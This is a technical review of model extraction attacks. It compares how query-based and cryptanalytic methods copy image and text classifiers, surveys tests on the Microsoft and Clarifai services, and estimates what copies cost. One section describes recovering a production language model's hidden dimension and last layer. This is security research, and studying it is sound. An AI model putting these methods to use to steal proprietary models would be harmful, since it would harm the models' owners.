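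The attack works perfectly against targets that few owners would want to sell. BERT-base, a widely used public encoder, produces 768 numbers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attached a private layer to it for two tasks, judging film reviews and MNLI, and compared frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones, whose weights the owner had trained further along with the last layer:

| Task | Encoder | Target's accuracy | Queries | Copy's fidelity |
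|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | frozen | 75% | 769 | 100% |
| Film reviews | fine-tuned | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| MNLI | frozen | 43% | 1,536 | 100% |
| MNLI | fine-tuned | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |

MNLI has three classes, so random guessing is right a third of the time. By that standard, the frozen target had learned little, and the copy of the fine-tuned target was not much better than chance. In general, the more the owner's training could change the encoder, the less faithful the copy was.

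Fine-tuning makes the attacker's equations slightly wrong. Suppose it moved the third sentence in the example from (2, 4) to (2, 3). The service now returns 1.5 for that sentence, but the attacker still uses (2, 4) and gets −0.67 instead of −1 for w₂, and 0.17 instead of 0.5 for b. Extra queries don't remove this error, because each new equation also contains an error.

Hard labels also stop the attack. In the example, scores of 1.5 and 5.5 would both come back as "favourable", so the attacker would learn only that the score is above zero. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect that rounding the probabilities or adding noise would also help the owner, but they did not test this.

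The equations can still be used against fine-tuned targets. The attacker starts from the public encoder and trains an ordinary copy on the target's answers, which moves the copy's encoder closer to the target's. The attacker then discards the copy's last layer and solves for a new one from the same answers, which takes no further queries. With a query budget equal to a tenth of the target's training set, the resulting copy was at least as accurate as one made by ordinary training in 17 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, with gains of up to three points. At about 1,000 to 1,500 queries, it was usually worse. For a news-topic classifier built on the encoder RoBERTa, solving for the last layer lowered fidelity from 91.7% to 81.9%, probably because the copy's encoder was still too far from the target's.

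Ordinary training from the shared encoder was enough to copy the BERT-base film-review classifier with 91.6% fidelity, using 1,536 Wikipedia sentences as queries. *Thieves of Sesame Street*, an earlier attack on models built from BERT, needed no training data when the copy also started from BERT, because even random sequences of words were effective queries.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows or guesses which public model the owner used. *Last One Standing* (2023), a comparison of ways to adapt language models, makes the same assumption, arguing that different base models perform recognisably differently. An attacker could also try the few most popular encoders and keep the one that best predicts some held-out answers, without sending new queries for each.

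### Whether better public weights make theft easier

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data so they can be adapted to many tasks. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) argues that image classifiers built from them are easier to copy because attackers can download the same foundation models. Raj and Varma compared targets built from ResNets, pre-trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, with targets built from vision transformers (ViTs), pre-trained on 14 million. The attacker obtained 5,000 hard labels for ImageNet pictures and used them to train only the last layer of ViT-L/16, the largest of the transformers.

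When the owners had also trained only the last layer, the copy of a CIFAR-10 target had 94.3% fidelity if the target was built from ViT-L/16, compared with 73.2% if it was built from ResNet-18. The figures were 60.5% and 40.2% for classifying rooms (Indoor-67), and 62.9% and 46.2% for classifying 256 kinds of object (Caltech-256).

Differences in accuracy explain much of the result on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 target was only 80.7% accurate, and its copy lost fidelity by being more accurate, at 83.0%. When the owners trained all the layers, every CIFAR-10 target was at least 96.5% accurate and the gap between ResNet and transformer targets almost disappeared: copies of ResNet targets had between 91% and 94% fidelity, and copies of the two transformer targets had 91.1% and 94.0%. Transformer targets were still easier to copy for rooms, but for the 256 objects, the copy of ViT-B/16 was less faithful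 than the copies of the two largest ResNets.

Raj and Varma's supplementary results also allow a direct comparison between matching public weights and stronger ones. In each case below, both sides trained only the last layer, so a matching copy shared every weight with the target except those in that layer:

| Target built from | Rooms: matching copy | Rooms: ViT-L/16 copy | Objects: matching copy | Objects: ViT-L/16 copy |
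|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41.9% | 40.2% | 25.3% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 45.2% | 39.6% | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.7% | 44.7% | 34.6% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 39.8% | 36.7% | 38.3% | 56.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | 58.7% | 49.7% | 61.2% | 54.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |

For the two transformer targets, starting from the matching weights made the copy five to nine points more faithful than starting from the larger network. For ResNet targets, the matching weights did slightly better on rooms in three of four cases and much worse on objects. Knowing the owner's starting point therefore helped reliably only when it was a strong network. Differences of two points mean little, since two runs with ViT-L/16 for both the target and the copy gave 60.5% and 58.5% for rooms.

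These experiments also show that the quality of the copy depends heavily on whether the target returns full probabilities or only hard labels. When the target and the copy both used ViT-L/16 with frozen weights, an attacker with full probabilities could have solved for the last layer with equations. ViT-L/16 produces 1,024 features per picture, so about 1,025 answers would in principle have determined that layer exactly. With hard labels, 5,000 answers gave only about 60% fidelity on rooms.

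### Calculating all the weights

An attacker who knows the exact architecture can in some cases calculate the weights of every layer, without public weights or any pictures. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the weights like a secret key and borrows methods from code-breaking. The attack works on networks whose units use the ReLU function, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its output bends only where a unit switches between zero and a positive value.

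The bends reveal the weights. Suppose a network with two inputs and one hidden unit computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 × max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 3).

The attacker holds x₂ at 0 and increases x₁. The output stays at zero until x₁ is 1, then rises with a slope of 6. At the bend, the slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by 2 in the x₂ direction, so the unit's two weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. Because the unit switches at (1, 0), weights of 3 and 1 require a constant of −3. The attacker can't tell a unit with weights of 3 and 1 whose output is multiplied by 2 from one with weights of 6 and 2 whose output is multiplied by 1, but both give the same function.

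In a larger network, the attacker must also find out on which side of the bend the unit is active, a step called sign recovery. The other units add their own slopes, so the output is usually not flat on either side, and the bend looks the same whichever way the unit switches. Once the attacker knows a layer's weights and signs, they can compute its outputs and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

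Deeper layers are harder to extract. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that if a unit in the previous layer is inactive near a deeper unit's bend, it contributes nothing there, so the attacker can't infer the weight connecting the two. The attacker then needs a different bend of the deeper unit, at a point where the earlier unit is active.

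Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 weights, using about three million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output never differed from the target's by more than 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout, can send arbitrary numbers as inputs, and gets unprocessed outputs computed at high precision. It also assumes that the network uses ReLU activations, which is the only assumption Carlini and colleagues consider essential.

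Later attacks work on deeper networks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) traces the failure of earlier attacks beyond the third hidden layer to problems with signs and numerical precision. It presents the first complete attack that avoids exponential running time on networks of significant depth, and identifies rounding errors as the main remaining limit.

The attack now also works with hard labels. The attacker follows the border between two classes, which also bends wherever a unit switches. Until recently, finding the signs from labels alone took so many queries that researchers tested this step with access to the target's internals. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) recovers the signs from bends the attacker has already collected. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, 50 bends per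 unit gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 units. *Normal Alignment* (2026) uses a related idea to recover all the signs without trying every combination.

Ito and colleagues then ran the complete attack on networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. They recovered every unit except those that were almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the target on at least 98.4% of 100,000 random inputs, though the test did not include real pictures. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for four hidden layers and 105 billion for six. The smaller network has about 13,500 weights, so the attack used almost 400,000 queries per weight. At $1 per thousand queries, the lowest price on Google Cloud's list for image labelling, copying this network would cost about $5.3 million.

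High agreement doesn't prove that an attack has found the right weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined weight recovery with training on the target's labels. When they removed the attack's access to the target's weights during sign recovery, the recovered signs became less accurate, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the target. The attack's success also depended heavily on the function the units apply. In their largest artificial network, the attack found between 51 and 57 units in the deepest hidden layer when the units used Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of negative values instead of zero. With ordinary ReLU it found none, even with access to the target's internals.

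A commercial image classifier violates several of these assumptions. It typically has millions of weights and accepts pixels only as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker can't place a query exactly on a bend. For now, attacks that recover all the weights mainly threaten small networks.

### Finding out the architecture

Some providers publish their model's architecture. Zhao and colleagues found that Clarifai did this but chose not to use the information. Unlike an ordinary customer, who sees only the model's answers, an attacker with access to the hardware can also use side channels. Oliynyk and colleagues list electromagnetic signals, power use, timing and the processor's cache as possible sources.

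In 2018, Oh and colleagues showed that a model's answers alone can reveal its design choices. They trained thousands of small digit classifiers with known designs, sent them the same inputs, and trained another model to predict a classifier's design from its answers. The method can recognise only the kinds of design the attacker included among the training classifiers, and training thousands of comparable networks takes far more computation for large models. Matching the architecture improves an ordinary copy so little that the effort would seldom be worthwhile for copying alone.

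A simple calculation reveals a language model's hidden dimension, h, exactly. The model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Its last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of h numbers, so the scores can vary in only h independent ways. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this fact to find h.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and its last layer gives the tokens the scores u, v and u + v. Three prompts might produce the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (0, 3, 3). The third score is always the sum of the first two, so however many lists of scores the attacker collects, only two are linearly independent. This reveals that the hidden dimension is 2. With a real model, the attacker sends more prompts than the hidden dimension and counts the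 linearly independent lists, allowing for rounding.

The attack confirmed that OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered their entire last layers for under $20. *Stealing part of a production language model* also reports finding the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo, and estimates that recovering its last layer would have cost less than $2,000. Unlike Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' attacker, this attacker doesn't know the inputs to the last layer, so the recovered weights are correct only up to a change of coordinates, and the earlier layers remain unknown.

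The services returned probabilities for only a short list of tokens, but customers could bring any token into that list by raising its score. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

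## Tests on commercial services

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers trained the target themselves and knew its accuracy and training data. Owners of commercial models usually reveal neither, and their services may refuse unusual inputs. For example, data-free attacks begin with images that look like noise, and *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) reports that commercial services initially reject such images.

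### Four case studies at Microsoft and Clarifai

Zhao and colleagues tried their attack on four commercial classifiers, two at Microsoft and two at Clarifai, which sold ready-made image classifiers. They told both companies beforehand and reported the results to them afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues created the Microsoft targets by uploading labelled pictures to Custom Vision. For traffic signs, they uploaded 31,368 pictures of 43 kinds of sign and gave the attacker the same pictures without labels. For flowers, they uploaded 1,360 pictures of 17 kinds and gave the attacker 6,146 pictures from a collection of 102 kinds. Clarifai had trained the other two targets on its own data. Its moderation service sorts images into gore, drugs, explicit, suggestive and safe, and its NSFW service detects only whether an image is "not safe for work". Zhao and colleagues attacked both services with pictures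 collected from the internet.

The table gives the fidelity of the copies at the smallest and largest budgets:

| Service | Who trained the target | Attacker's pictures | Queries | Cost | Random sampling | Best pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | the researchers, on Microsoft's service | the target's training set | 1,000 | $2.00 | 27.85% | 34.29% |
| | | | 4,000 | $8.00 | 41.84% | 47.21% |
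| Microsoft, flowers | the researchers, on Microsoft's service | another flower collection | 500 | $1.00 | 17.25% | 33.53% |
| | | | 1,500 | $3.00 | 22.35% | 50.00% |
| Clarifai, moderation | Clarifai | 15,000 from the internet | 240 | $0.29 | 73.52% | 83.42% |
| | | | 960 | $1.15 | 79.74% | 85.10% |
| Clarifai, NSFW | Clarifai | 5,000 from the internet | 360 | $0.43 | 48.50% | 84.05% |
| | | | 1,080 | $1.30 | 50.25% | 91.50% |

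The last column shows the best of four pre-training methods, which was MoCo for traffic signs and SimCLR for the rest. An attacker has to pick a method without seeing these results, and a wrong choice can produce a worse copy. With 1,080 queries to the NSFW service, MoCo reached only 58.75%, although it had been the best on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On the moderation service, it did worse than random sampling at the two larger query budgets. Zhao and colleagues suspect that SimCLR did better because its training is more like supervised learning, but that doesn't explain why MoCo did best in the local tests.

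### Traffic signs and flowers

The traffic-sign result is surprisingly weak, given that the attacker had the target's own training pictures, the best data an attacker can have. After 4,000 queries, the copy agreed with the target less than half the time. Pre-training added about five points. At 1,000 queries, the copies pre-trained with SimCLR (24.12%) and the basic autoencoder (16.52%) were worse than the one without pre-training. Mirroring and colour changes may have hurt SimCLR, since direction and colour distinguish many signs, but the autoencoder must have failed for another reason.

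Zhao and colleagues write that an attacker might have the training set because it leaked or because the attacker uploaded it. An uploader would seldom need to copy the model through queries, though, because Custom Vision, according to Microsoft, lets customers export their trained models for offline use.

Pre-training raised fidelity on flowers from 22.35% to 50.00%. The attacker's collection contains 102 kinds of flower, but the target has only 17 classes, so it labels at least 85 of those kinds as a different flower. Many of the labels the attacker received were therefore for flowers that were not in the test.

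Thirteen of the 15 published flower scores are multiples of 1/170, which suggests that the test set had only 170 pictures, or ten per class. If so, SimCLR's lead over random sampling at the largest budget was 47 pictures, far too many to be luck, while the denoising autoencoder's lead over the basic one was only eight.

### The content filters

Zhao and colleagues' best-known result is 95.1% fidelity for $2.16 on the NSFW service. It took 1,800 queries, more than the largest query budget in the table.

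Random sampling scored about 50% on this service at every budget, which is how often a coin toss would agree with a two-class target, whatever the mix of test pictures. The copy without pre-training had therefore learned nothing useful from 1,080 answers, so the 41-point gap reflects the baseline's failure as well as the attack's success. Yu and colleagues had also sent random pictures to Clarifai's NSFW service, but their substitute started from public ImageNet weights and was 76.10% accurate with 1,500 queries.

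Zhao and colleagues' attacker also knew roughly how each picture should be classified before sending it, because Zhao and colleagues collected the pictures by category, with 2,500 for each of the two NSFW categories and 3,000 for each of the five moderation categories. A classifier trained on those rough labels would need no queries and might still agree with the target fairly often, since Clarifai's NSFW model was 92.10% accurate on Yu and colleagues' test pictures. Zhao and colleagues do not report results for such a classifier, so it is unclear how much of the 95.1% came from the target's answers.

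On the moderation service, a copy without pre-training reached 73.52% fidelity across five categories after 240 random queries, although the same network had learned nothing from 1,080 queries on a two-category task. The service may have given most of the test pictures the same label, in which case a copy that always gave that label would score well. The paper doesn't report how often each label occurred. Pre-training raised fidelity to 83.42% at 240 queries, and quadrupling the queries then added less than two percentage points.

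Clarifai says on its *nsfw-recognition* page that it trained and tested the model on about 8 million images. Zhao and colleagues collected both the attacker's images and the 2,000 images they used to test their copy. High agreement on those 2,000 images doesn't show that the copy also matches Clarifai's model on the unusual images in the company's much larger dataset.

### Earlier tests on five platforms

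In 2020, Yu and colleagues attacked services from Microsoft, Clarifai, IBM, Google and the face-recognition platform Face++. They uploaded the training data for the Microsoft, IBM and Google models, while Clarifai and Face++ had trained their own models. Their method, FeatureFool, alters pictures so that they lie near the copy's class boundaries. The table gives the accuracy of the copies at the largest budget reported for each service.

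| Platform and task | Target's accuracy | Queries | Cost | Random pictures | FeatureFool pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 43 traffic signs | 77.93% | 2,150 | $2.15 | 70.03% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, 102 flowers | 90.69% | 2,550 | $7.65 | 79.22% | 88.14% |
| Clarifai, NSFW | 92.10% | 1,500 | $1.80 | 76.10% | 91.60% |
| Face++, 7 emotions | 72.10% | 2,000 | $1.00 | 58.10% | 70.76% |
| IBM, 83 people's faces | 84.94% | 3,320 | – | – | 83.73% |
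| Google, 102 flowers | 89.22% | 2,550 | – | 60.10% | 88.14% |

All copies made with FeatureFool pictures came within about three percentage points of the target's accuracy. However, the attack failed with very few queries, even with good starting weights. A copy made with 430 queries, about ten per traffic sign, was only 15.96% accurate.

The advantage of altered pictures over random ones depended on the number of queries. For traffic signs, it fell from 22 points at 1,290 queries to 6 points at 2,150. It also varied between services in a way that is hard to explain. The Microsoft and Google flower models were trained on the same dataset and were almost equally accurate, and the two copies made with FeatureFool had the same accuracy. But with random pictures, the copy of Google's model was 19 points less accurate than the copy of Microsoft's.

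The choice of starting network also affected the results. For emotion recognition, VGGFace, a network trained to identify 2,622 people, was the best in every comparison. Yu and colleagues advise an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture to start from a complex network trained on a related task.

### Why the two sets of results cannot be ranked

Yu and colleagues report the copy's accuracy, both in absolute terms and as a percentage of the target's accuracy, whereas Zhao and colleagues report fidelity, which measures how often the copy agrees with the target. A copy can match the target's accuracy and still classify many images differently.

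Liang and colleagues appear to have mistaken a ratio of accuracies for fidelity when they cite Yu and colleagues as reporting 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy for Face++. In Yu and colleagues' results, the copy made with random pictures had an accuracy of 58.10%, and 80.58% is that number divided by the target's accuracy of 72.10%.

Accuracy does set limits on fidelity. If the target has accuracy a and the copy has accuracy b, both are right on at least a + b − 100% of the test pictures. They also disagree wherever only one of them is right, so fidelity can't exceed 100% minus the difference between a and b. For Yu and colleagues' traffic-sign copy, these limits are

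77.93% + 76.05% − 100% ≈ 54.0% and 100% − (77.93% − 76.05%) ≈ 98.1%.

Even the lower limit is above the 47.21% that Zhao and colleagues reached with almost twice as many queries. Both targets were built with the same Microsoft service from the same collection of signs, though they were separate models. Yu and colleagues most likely did better because they started their substitute from ImageNet weights and retrained only its last layers. If so, pretraining on a million labelled photographs helped more than self-supervised training on the target's own pictures.

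For the NSFW service, the limits are 83.7% and 99.5%. Zhao and colleagues' 95.1% is between them, so either copy could be more faithful. The two teams may also have labelled images differently. Yu and colleagues describe an image as NSFW if the service's score is above 0.85, while Zhao and colleagues use whichever label has the higher score. An image with an NSFW score of 0.7 would therefore be safe under Yu and colleagues' rule but NSFW under Zhao and colleagues'.

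The flower tests involved different tasks. In Yu and colleagues' test, the target model had to recognise 102 kinds of flower, and the attacker used pictures of those same kinds. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the attacker used a collection of 102 kinds to copy a model that classified 17.

Zhao and colleagues also reran Yu and colleagues' attack on all four services they tested, and it did worse than their own attack. The rerun may have left out Yu and colleagues' pre-trained networks. On the NSFW service, the strongest rival attack was the one that sends random pictures.

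### Laboratory gains on commercial services

Liang and colleagues tested whether techniques that reduce the number of queries needed in the laboratory also do so on commercial services. They copied classifiers that detect emotions in faces and sentiment in reviews. They queried the services with pictures or texts from 80% of a public dataset and used the other 20% as the test set.

Microsoft had already closed its emotion service to prevent misuse. The results for that service evidently come from HAPI, a public collection of answers that other researchers obtained from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Amazon's emotion service was still running, and Liang and colleagues queried it in 2023.

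The researchers also ran the same techniques against their own CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows how many points of fidelity each technique added to a copy made from random queries. MixMatch trains the substitute on both unlabelled pictures and the target model's answers, and k-centre selects varied queries.

| Technique | Queries | Own CIFAR-10 target | Microsoft emotions | Amazon emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
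| MixMatch | 256 | +14.3 | +1.3 | +8.3 |
| MixMatch | 1,024 | +29.8 | +1.3 | +5.4 |
| MixMatch | 2,048 | +7.2 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| k-centre | 1,024 | +10.5 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| k-centre | 2,048 | +5.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| k-centre | 4,096 | +3.9 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

Almost all the gains were smaller on the commercial services, and k-centre mostly lowered fidelity. The 29.8-point difference is partly due to chance, because the random-query copy did slightly worse with 1,024 queries than with 512. Liang and colleagues think commercial models are harder to learn from because they are more complex and trained on more data.

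Another reason is that fidelity to the Microsoft model had little room to rise. With only 256 random queries, the copy already had 68.94% fidelity, and with all of the roughly 12,000 available it had 84.35%. A small gain in fidelity can therefore save many queries. By straight-line interpolation, 1,024 queries with MixMatch gave the same fidelity as about 1,700 random ones on Microsoft's service, and 256 gave the same as about 660 on Amazon's. Unlabelled data still saved about 40% to 60% of the queries.

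Pre-trained weights helped more with text than with images. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet or on faces helped only slightly with emotion recognition, where the attacker had thousands of answers, but starting from a pre-trained language network helped greatly with film reviews. A copy of Amazon's sentiment service built from the language network XLNet had 36.39% fidelity when it started from random weights and 84.50% with public pre-trained weights. For Microsoft's service, the figures were 65.78% and 86.19%. A network that starts from random weights has to learn English from the target's answers, which contain only sentiment labels and scores.

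Altered pictures gave mixed results. On Amazon's service, a standard alteration method called CW raised fidelity by an average of 5.6 points on FER+, a set of black-and-white faces. On Face++, with 1,024 queries from the same set, fidelity was 72.61% with unaltered pictures and 45.60% and 41.65% with the two kinds of altered picture. In Yu and colleagues' test on Face++, every kind of altered picture had beaten random ones. Their substitute started from a face-recognition network, while Liang and colleagues' started from random weights by default, so its decision boundaries may have been far from the target's.

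Liang and colleagues' results also vary for reasons they don't explain. Their basic attack on Amazon's service, with 2,048 pictures from the same dataset, had 57.07% fidelity in one comparison and 45.94% in another. Differences of one or two percentage points are therefore weak evidence for or against a technique.

### Copies tested on other pictures

Liang and colleagues also tested each copy on datasets that the attacker hadn't used. KDEF, the set that Yu and colleagues used against Face++, contains portraits of people asked to make exaggerated expressions. A copy of Amazon's service made with KDEF matched the service's output on 77.78% of other KDEF pictures, but on only 33% to 37% of pictures from the three other sets.

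Copies made with EXPW, a much larger set of faces photographed at social events, worked on a wider range of pictures. The EXPW copy of Microsoft's service had 84.31% fidelity on EXPW and above 83% on two other sets. EXPW's size probably helped, since it allowed about 27,000 queries. But size was probably not the only reason, because FER+ provided about as many queries as KDEF and its copies also did much better than KDEF's on unfamiliar pictures. An attacker who tested the KDEF copies only on KDEF pictures would overestimate them, as with the generated pictures in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiment.

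### Whether services became harder to copy

HAPI holds about 1.76 million answers, including answers from different years to the same inputs. This let Liang and colleagues run the same attack on the 2020, 2021 and 2022 versions of several services. HAPI records only the top class and its score, so they divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. If one of seven emotions had a score of 0.70, for example, each of the other six received 0.05.

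Liang and colleagues found no general trend towards services becoming harder to copy. The largest change in emotion recognition was at Microsoft, where fidelity on FER+ rose by 5.93 points between 2020 and 2021. Microsoft's own accuracy on those pictures rose by about three points over the same period, so the improved model probably made the copy more faithful. Amazon's sentiment service became slightly harder to copy, with fidelity falling by 2.43 points between 2020 and 2021 and by 0.20 the year after. The researchers do not consider that fall statistically significant, and they believe that most of the platforms had no specific defence against copying.

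Stored answers can support only part of that conclusion. They would show whether a service had started to round or distort its scores for everyone, but not whether it watches for suspicious customers and blocks them or changes their answers, because the people who collected HAPI weren't carrying out an attack. The successful attacks on live services are better evidence about such targeted defenses, but they cover few services and used at most tens of thousands of queries.

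### The services in 2026

Microsoft plans to retire Custom Vision but will support existing customers until 25 September 2028. The replacements it suggests include generative models that customers prompt with text.

It is less clear whether Clarifai still offers its moderation filter and NSFW filter. *Decommissioning Legacy Models* announced that the company would close most of its older models to public requests on 31 December 2025. It names 15 of them, and neither filter is on the list. *Release 11.11* (2025) limited Clarifai's shared service to a selected set of models, so customers must run any other model on computers reserved for them.

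In May 2026, the cloud company Nebius (2026) announced that Clarifai's founder and core engineers were joining it. Nebius also licensed Clarifai's software for running models, but not its older image models. Ximilar, a competitor trying to win Clarifai's customers, says in *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026* that Clarifai will stop taking new payments after 17 June.

Clarifai had already been moving customers away from single-purpose classifiers. *Choosing the Right Models for Vision, OCR and Language Tasks* (2025), a Clarifai guide, recommends MM-Poly-8B, a general model that accepts images and written instructions. The guide's sample instruction lists the same five categories as the moderation service that Zhao and colleagues copied. Customers write the categories into each request to such a model, so an attacker can choose which categories the copy learns to distinguish. Customers with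 specialised needs can still train their own classifiers on Clarifai's platform from a short list of templates, which includes ResNet-50 and InceptionV2. An attacker who knows that a classifier came from this platform therefore has only a few architectures to consider.

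## What the copy costs and what it is worth

The copies of Clarifai's services cost a few dollars in queries. The obvious alternative for an attacker is to pay people to label the same pictures, so whether the copies are a bargain depends on how they compare with that.

### The target as a labelling service

Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker with good data gets little from the target except labels. They gave the attacker part of the target's training set and trained three versions of the copy on it. One learned from the target's full probabilities, one from its hard labels, and one from the dataset's true labels, with no queries. The three versions were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10, on MNLI and on three other image tasks (rooms, birds and 256 kinds of object). With 30% of the training set, they also improved at the same pace during training, so the target's answers saved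 no computing time.

Full probabilities gave some advantage when the attacker had only 5% of the training set. They also helped attackers who filled their budget with unrelated images, but this benefit shrank quickly as the attacker's own data grew. For an attacker with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 45,000 images of static, full probabilities raised accuracy from 81.31% to 82.56%.

The design of the test probably explains part of the result. The attacker queried the target with the target's own training images, and a network usually assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class for images it was trained on. An answer of 0.999 for "cat" contains little more information than the label "cat" alone, so the three sets of labels may have been almost identical.

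A target's answers can improve a substitute more when the target's owner had much more data than the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with the classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. With a tenth of ImageNet, their best substitute was 64.5% accurate when trained on the target's answers and 62.5% when trained on ImageNet's own labels. They consider such gains significant because the best published accuracy on ImageNet was rising by about one point a year. With all of ImageNet, the target's answers added only about half a point to top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose true label is among the substitute's five best guesses.

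One of the copies that Oliynyk and colleagues made fits the labelling account well. Their target, a 34-layer network trained from scratch, was 93.61% accurate. The copy had the same architecture but started from ImageNet weights, and after training on 45,000 hard labels from the target, it was 96.67% accurate. The target's labels were mostly correct, but they can't by themselves account for the copy's higher accuracy, and much of the difference came from the public weights.

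### What the labels would cost elsewhere

Shafran and colleagues compare the attacker's costs with the owner's. Suppose the owner uses n examples and pays p to label and c to collect each one, while the attacker uses nₐ examples at prices pₐ and cₐ. Copying then saves money if

nₐ(pₐ + cₐ) < n(p + c).

Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at an Amazon price of $0.04 each costs $2,400. This estimate treats collection as free, because anyone can gather photographs of cats and lorries from the web. An attack with 20 million queries, such as the data-free attack by Truong and colleagues, saves money only if each query costs less than $2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012. An attack that sends 3,000 real images breaks even at $2,400 / 3,000 = $0.80 per query.

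The table adds the cost at the $1.20 per thousand queries that Zhao and colleagues paid Clarifai. CIFAR-10 was not a Clarifai service, so these sums only illustrate the scale:

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Break-even price per query | Cost at $1.20 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,000 | – | $0.80 | $3.60 |
| Training images | 5,000 | 79.21% | $0.48 | $6 |
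| Training images | 25,000 | 92.09% | $0.096 | $30 |
| Artificial images | 20,000,000 | 88.1% | $0.00012 | $24,000 |

The data-free attack costs ten times as much as labelling the whole dataset. The attacks with training images cost far less than labelling, but the $0.80 and $2,400 figures are for classifiers of different accuracy. The $2,400 pays for the labels behind a classifier that is about 95% accurate, and a copy made with 3,000 images would be far less accurate.

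If the attacker uses the target only to label images, it is fairer to compare its price with what people would charge to label the same images. People would label 3,000 images for $120, at $0.04 each, and the target would label them for $3.60. Labelling all 50,000 training images would cost $2,000 with people and $60 with the target. The target is about 33 times cheaper per label, but human labels are cheap enough that the attacker would save less than $2,000 in total, so copying this classifier is not worth much.

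Human labels can cost less than $0.04 per image. AWS's price list, *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, starts at $0.012 per image-classification task for the worker's pay. Customers can have several workers label each image to catch mistakes, according to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*. Three workers at the lowest rate cost $0.036 per image, and even one costs ten times as much as a query to Clarifai.

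The formula leaves out the cost of training, although Shafran and colleagues list it among the costs of a model. Jagielski and colleagues cite a training run on hardware costing $61,000 and write that finding a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final training. An attacker also has to train a model but may need fewer experiments if a public network already suits the task.

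It also omits the value of no longer paying for the service. At $1.20 per thousand, a customer who classifies ten million pictures a month pays $12,000. A good copy would replace that bill with the cost of running the copy, and its maker could sell predictions to others at a lower price. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues call the pricing of models an open question and treat the cost of queries as a lower bound. They also recommend counting the queries that label the attacker's validation images, which the sums above leave out.

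### When labels are expensive

Shafran and colleagues conclude that the threat from extraction is often exaggerated, but they make an exception for data such as medical images, where the assumption that people will label the attacker's data cheaply may not hold. At $1.20 per thousand, 20 million queries cost $24,000, the same as 60,000 human labels at $0.40 each. If labels cost more than that, even the data-free attack is cheaper than labelling the dataset. Zhao and colleagues quote a price of $6 per image from the labelling company Scale, which would bring the cost of 60,000 labels to $360,000.

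Even when labels are expensive, an attacker may still have to pay for data. Suppose a hospital scan costs $10 to obtain and $5 for a specialist to label. An owner with 10,000 labeled scans has spent $150,000. An attacker who needs as many equally good scans pays $100,000 for them and $12 for queries, so copying saves just under $50,000. The saving is much larger if suitable scans are free, as they were for the attacker who copied the gallbladder-cancer classifier using frames from public ultrasound videos.

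### Cheap copies without real pictures

The cost model is also wrong that an attacker without good data must send millions of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues' attack used pictures from Stable Diffusion and produced a copy that was 78.5% accurate with 10,000 hard labels, which would cost $12 at Clarifai's price. One earlier data-free attack in their comparison needed 20 million hard labels, or $24,000, to reach 78.7%.

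*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a better copy from fewer queries. Diffusion models are image generators such as Stable Diffusion. With 5,000 soft-label queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 target reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with the target's 93.9%. With the same number of queries, five older data-free attacks reached between 10.7% and 13.4%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

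These attacks show that an attacker needs neither real pictures nor a large budget. They are weaker evidence that the target contributes more than labels. In Oliynyk and colleagues' attack, the prompt used to generate each picture already gave a probable label, and the target's label usually matched it. An attacker could therefore probably have achieved a similar result by training on the class names in the prompts, without querying the target.

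Real photographs would also be better value. In the same experiments, training on 1,000 original images labelled by the target produced a copy with 82.5% fidelity and 82.3% accuracy. Someone who had those photographs could pay people $40 to label them. The generated pictures are useful mainly to an attacker who can't get suitable photographs.

### Copying the target's mistakes

Shafran and colleagues measure success by accuracy and exclude attacks that aim for fidelity. Fidelity matters when the copy is used to prepare another attack on the target, such as finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance. People who label pictures correctly can't supply the target's mistakes or confidence levels, so they can't fully replace it for reconnaissance.

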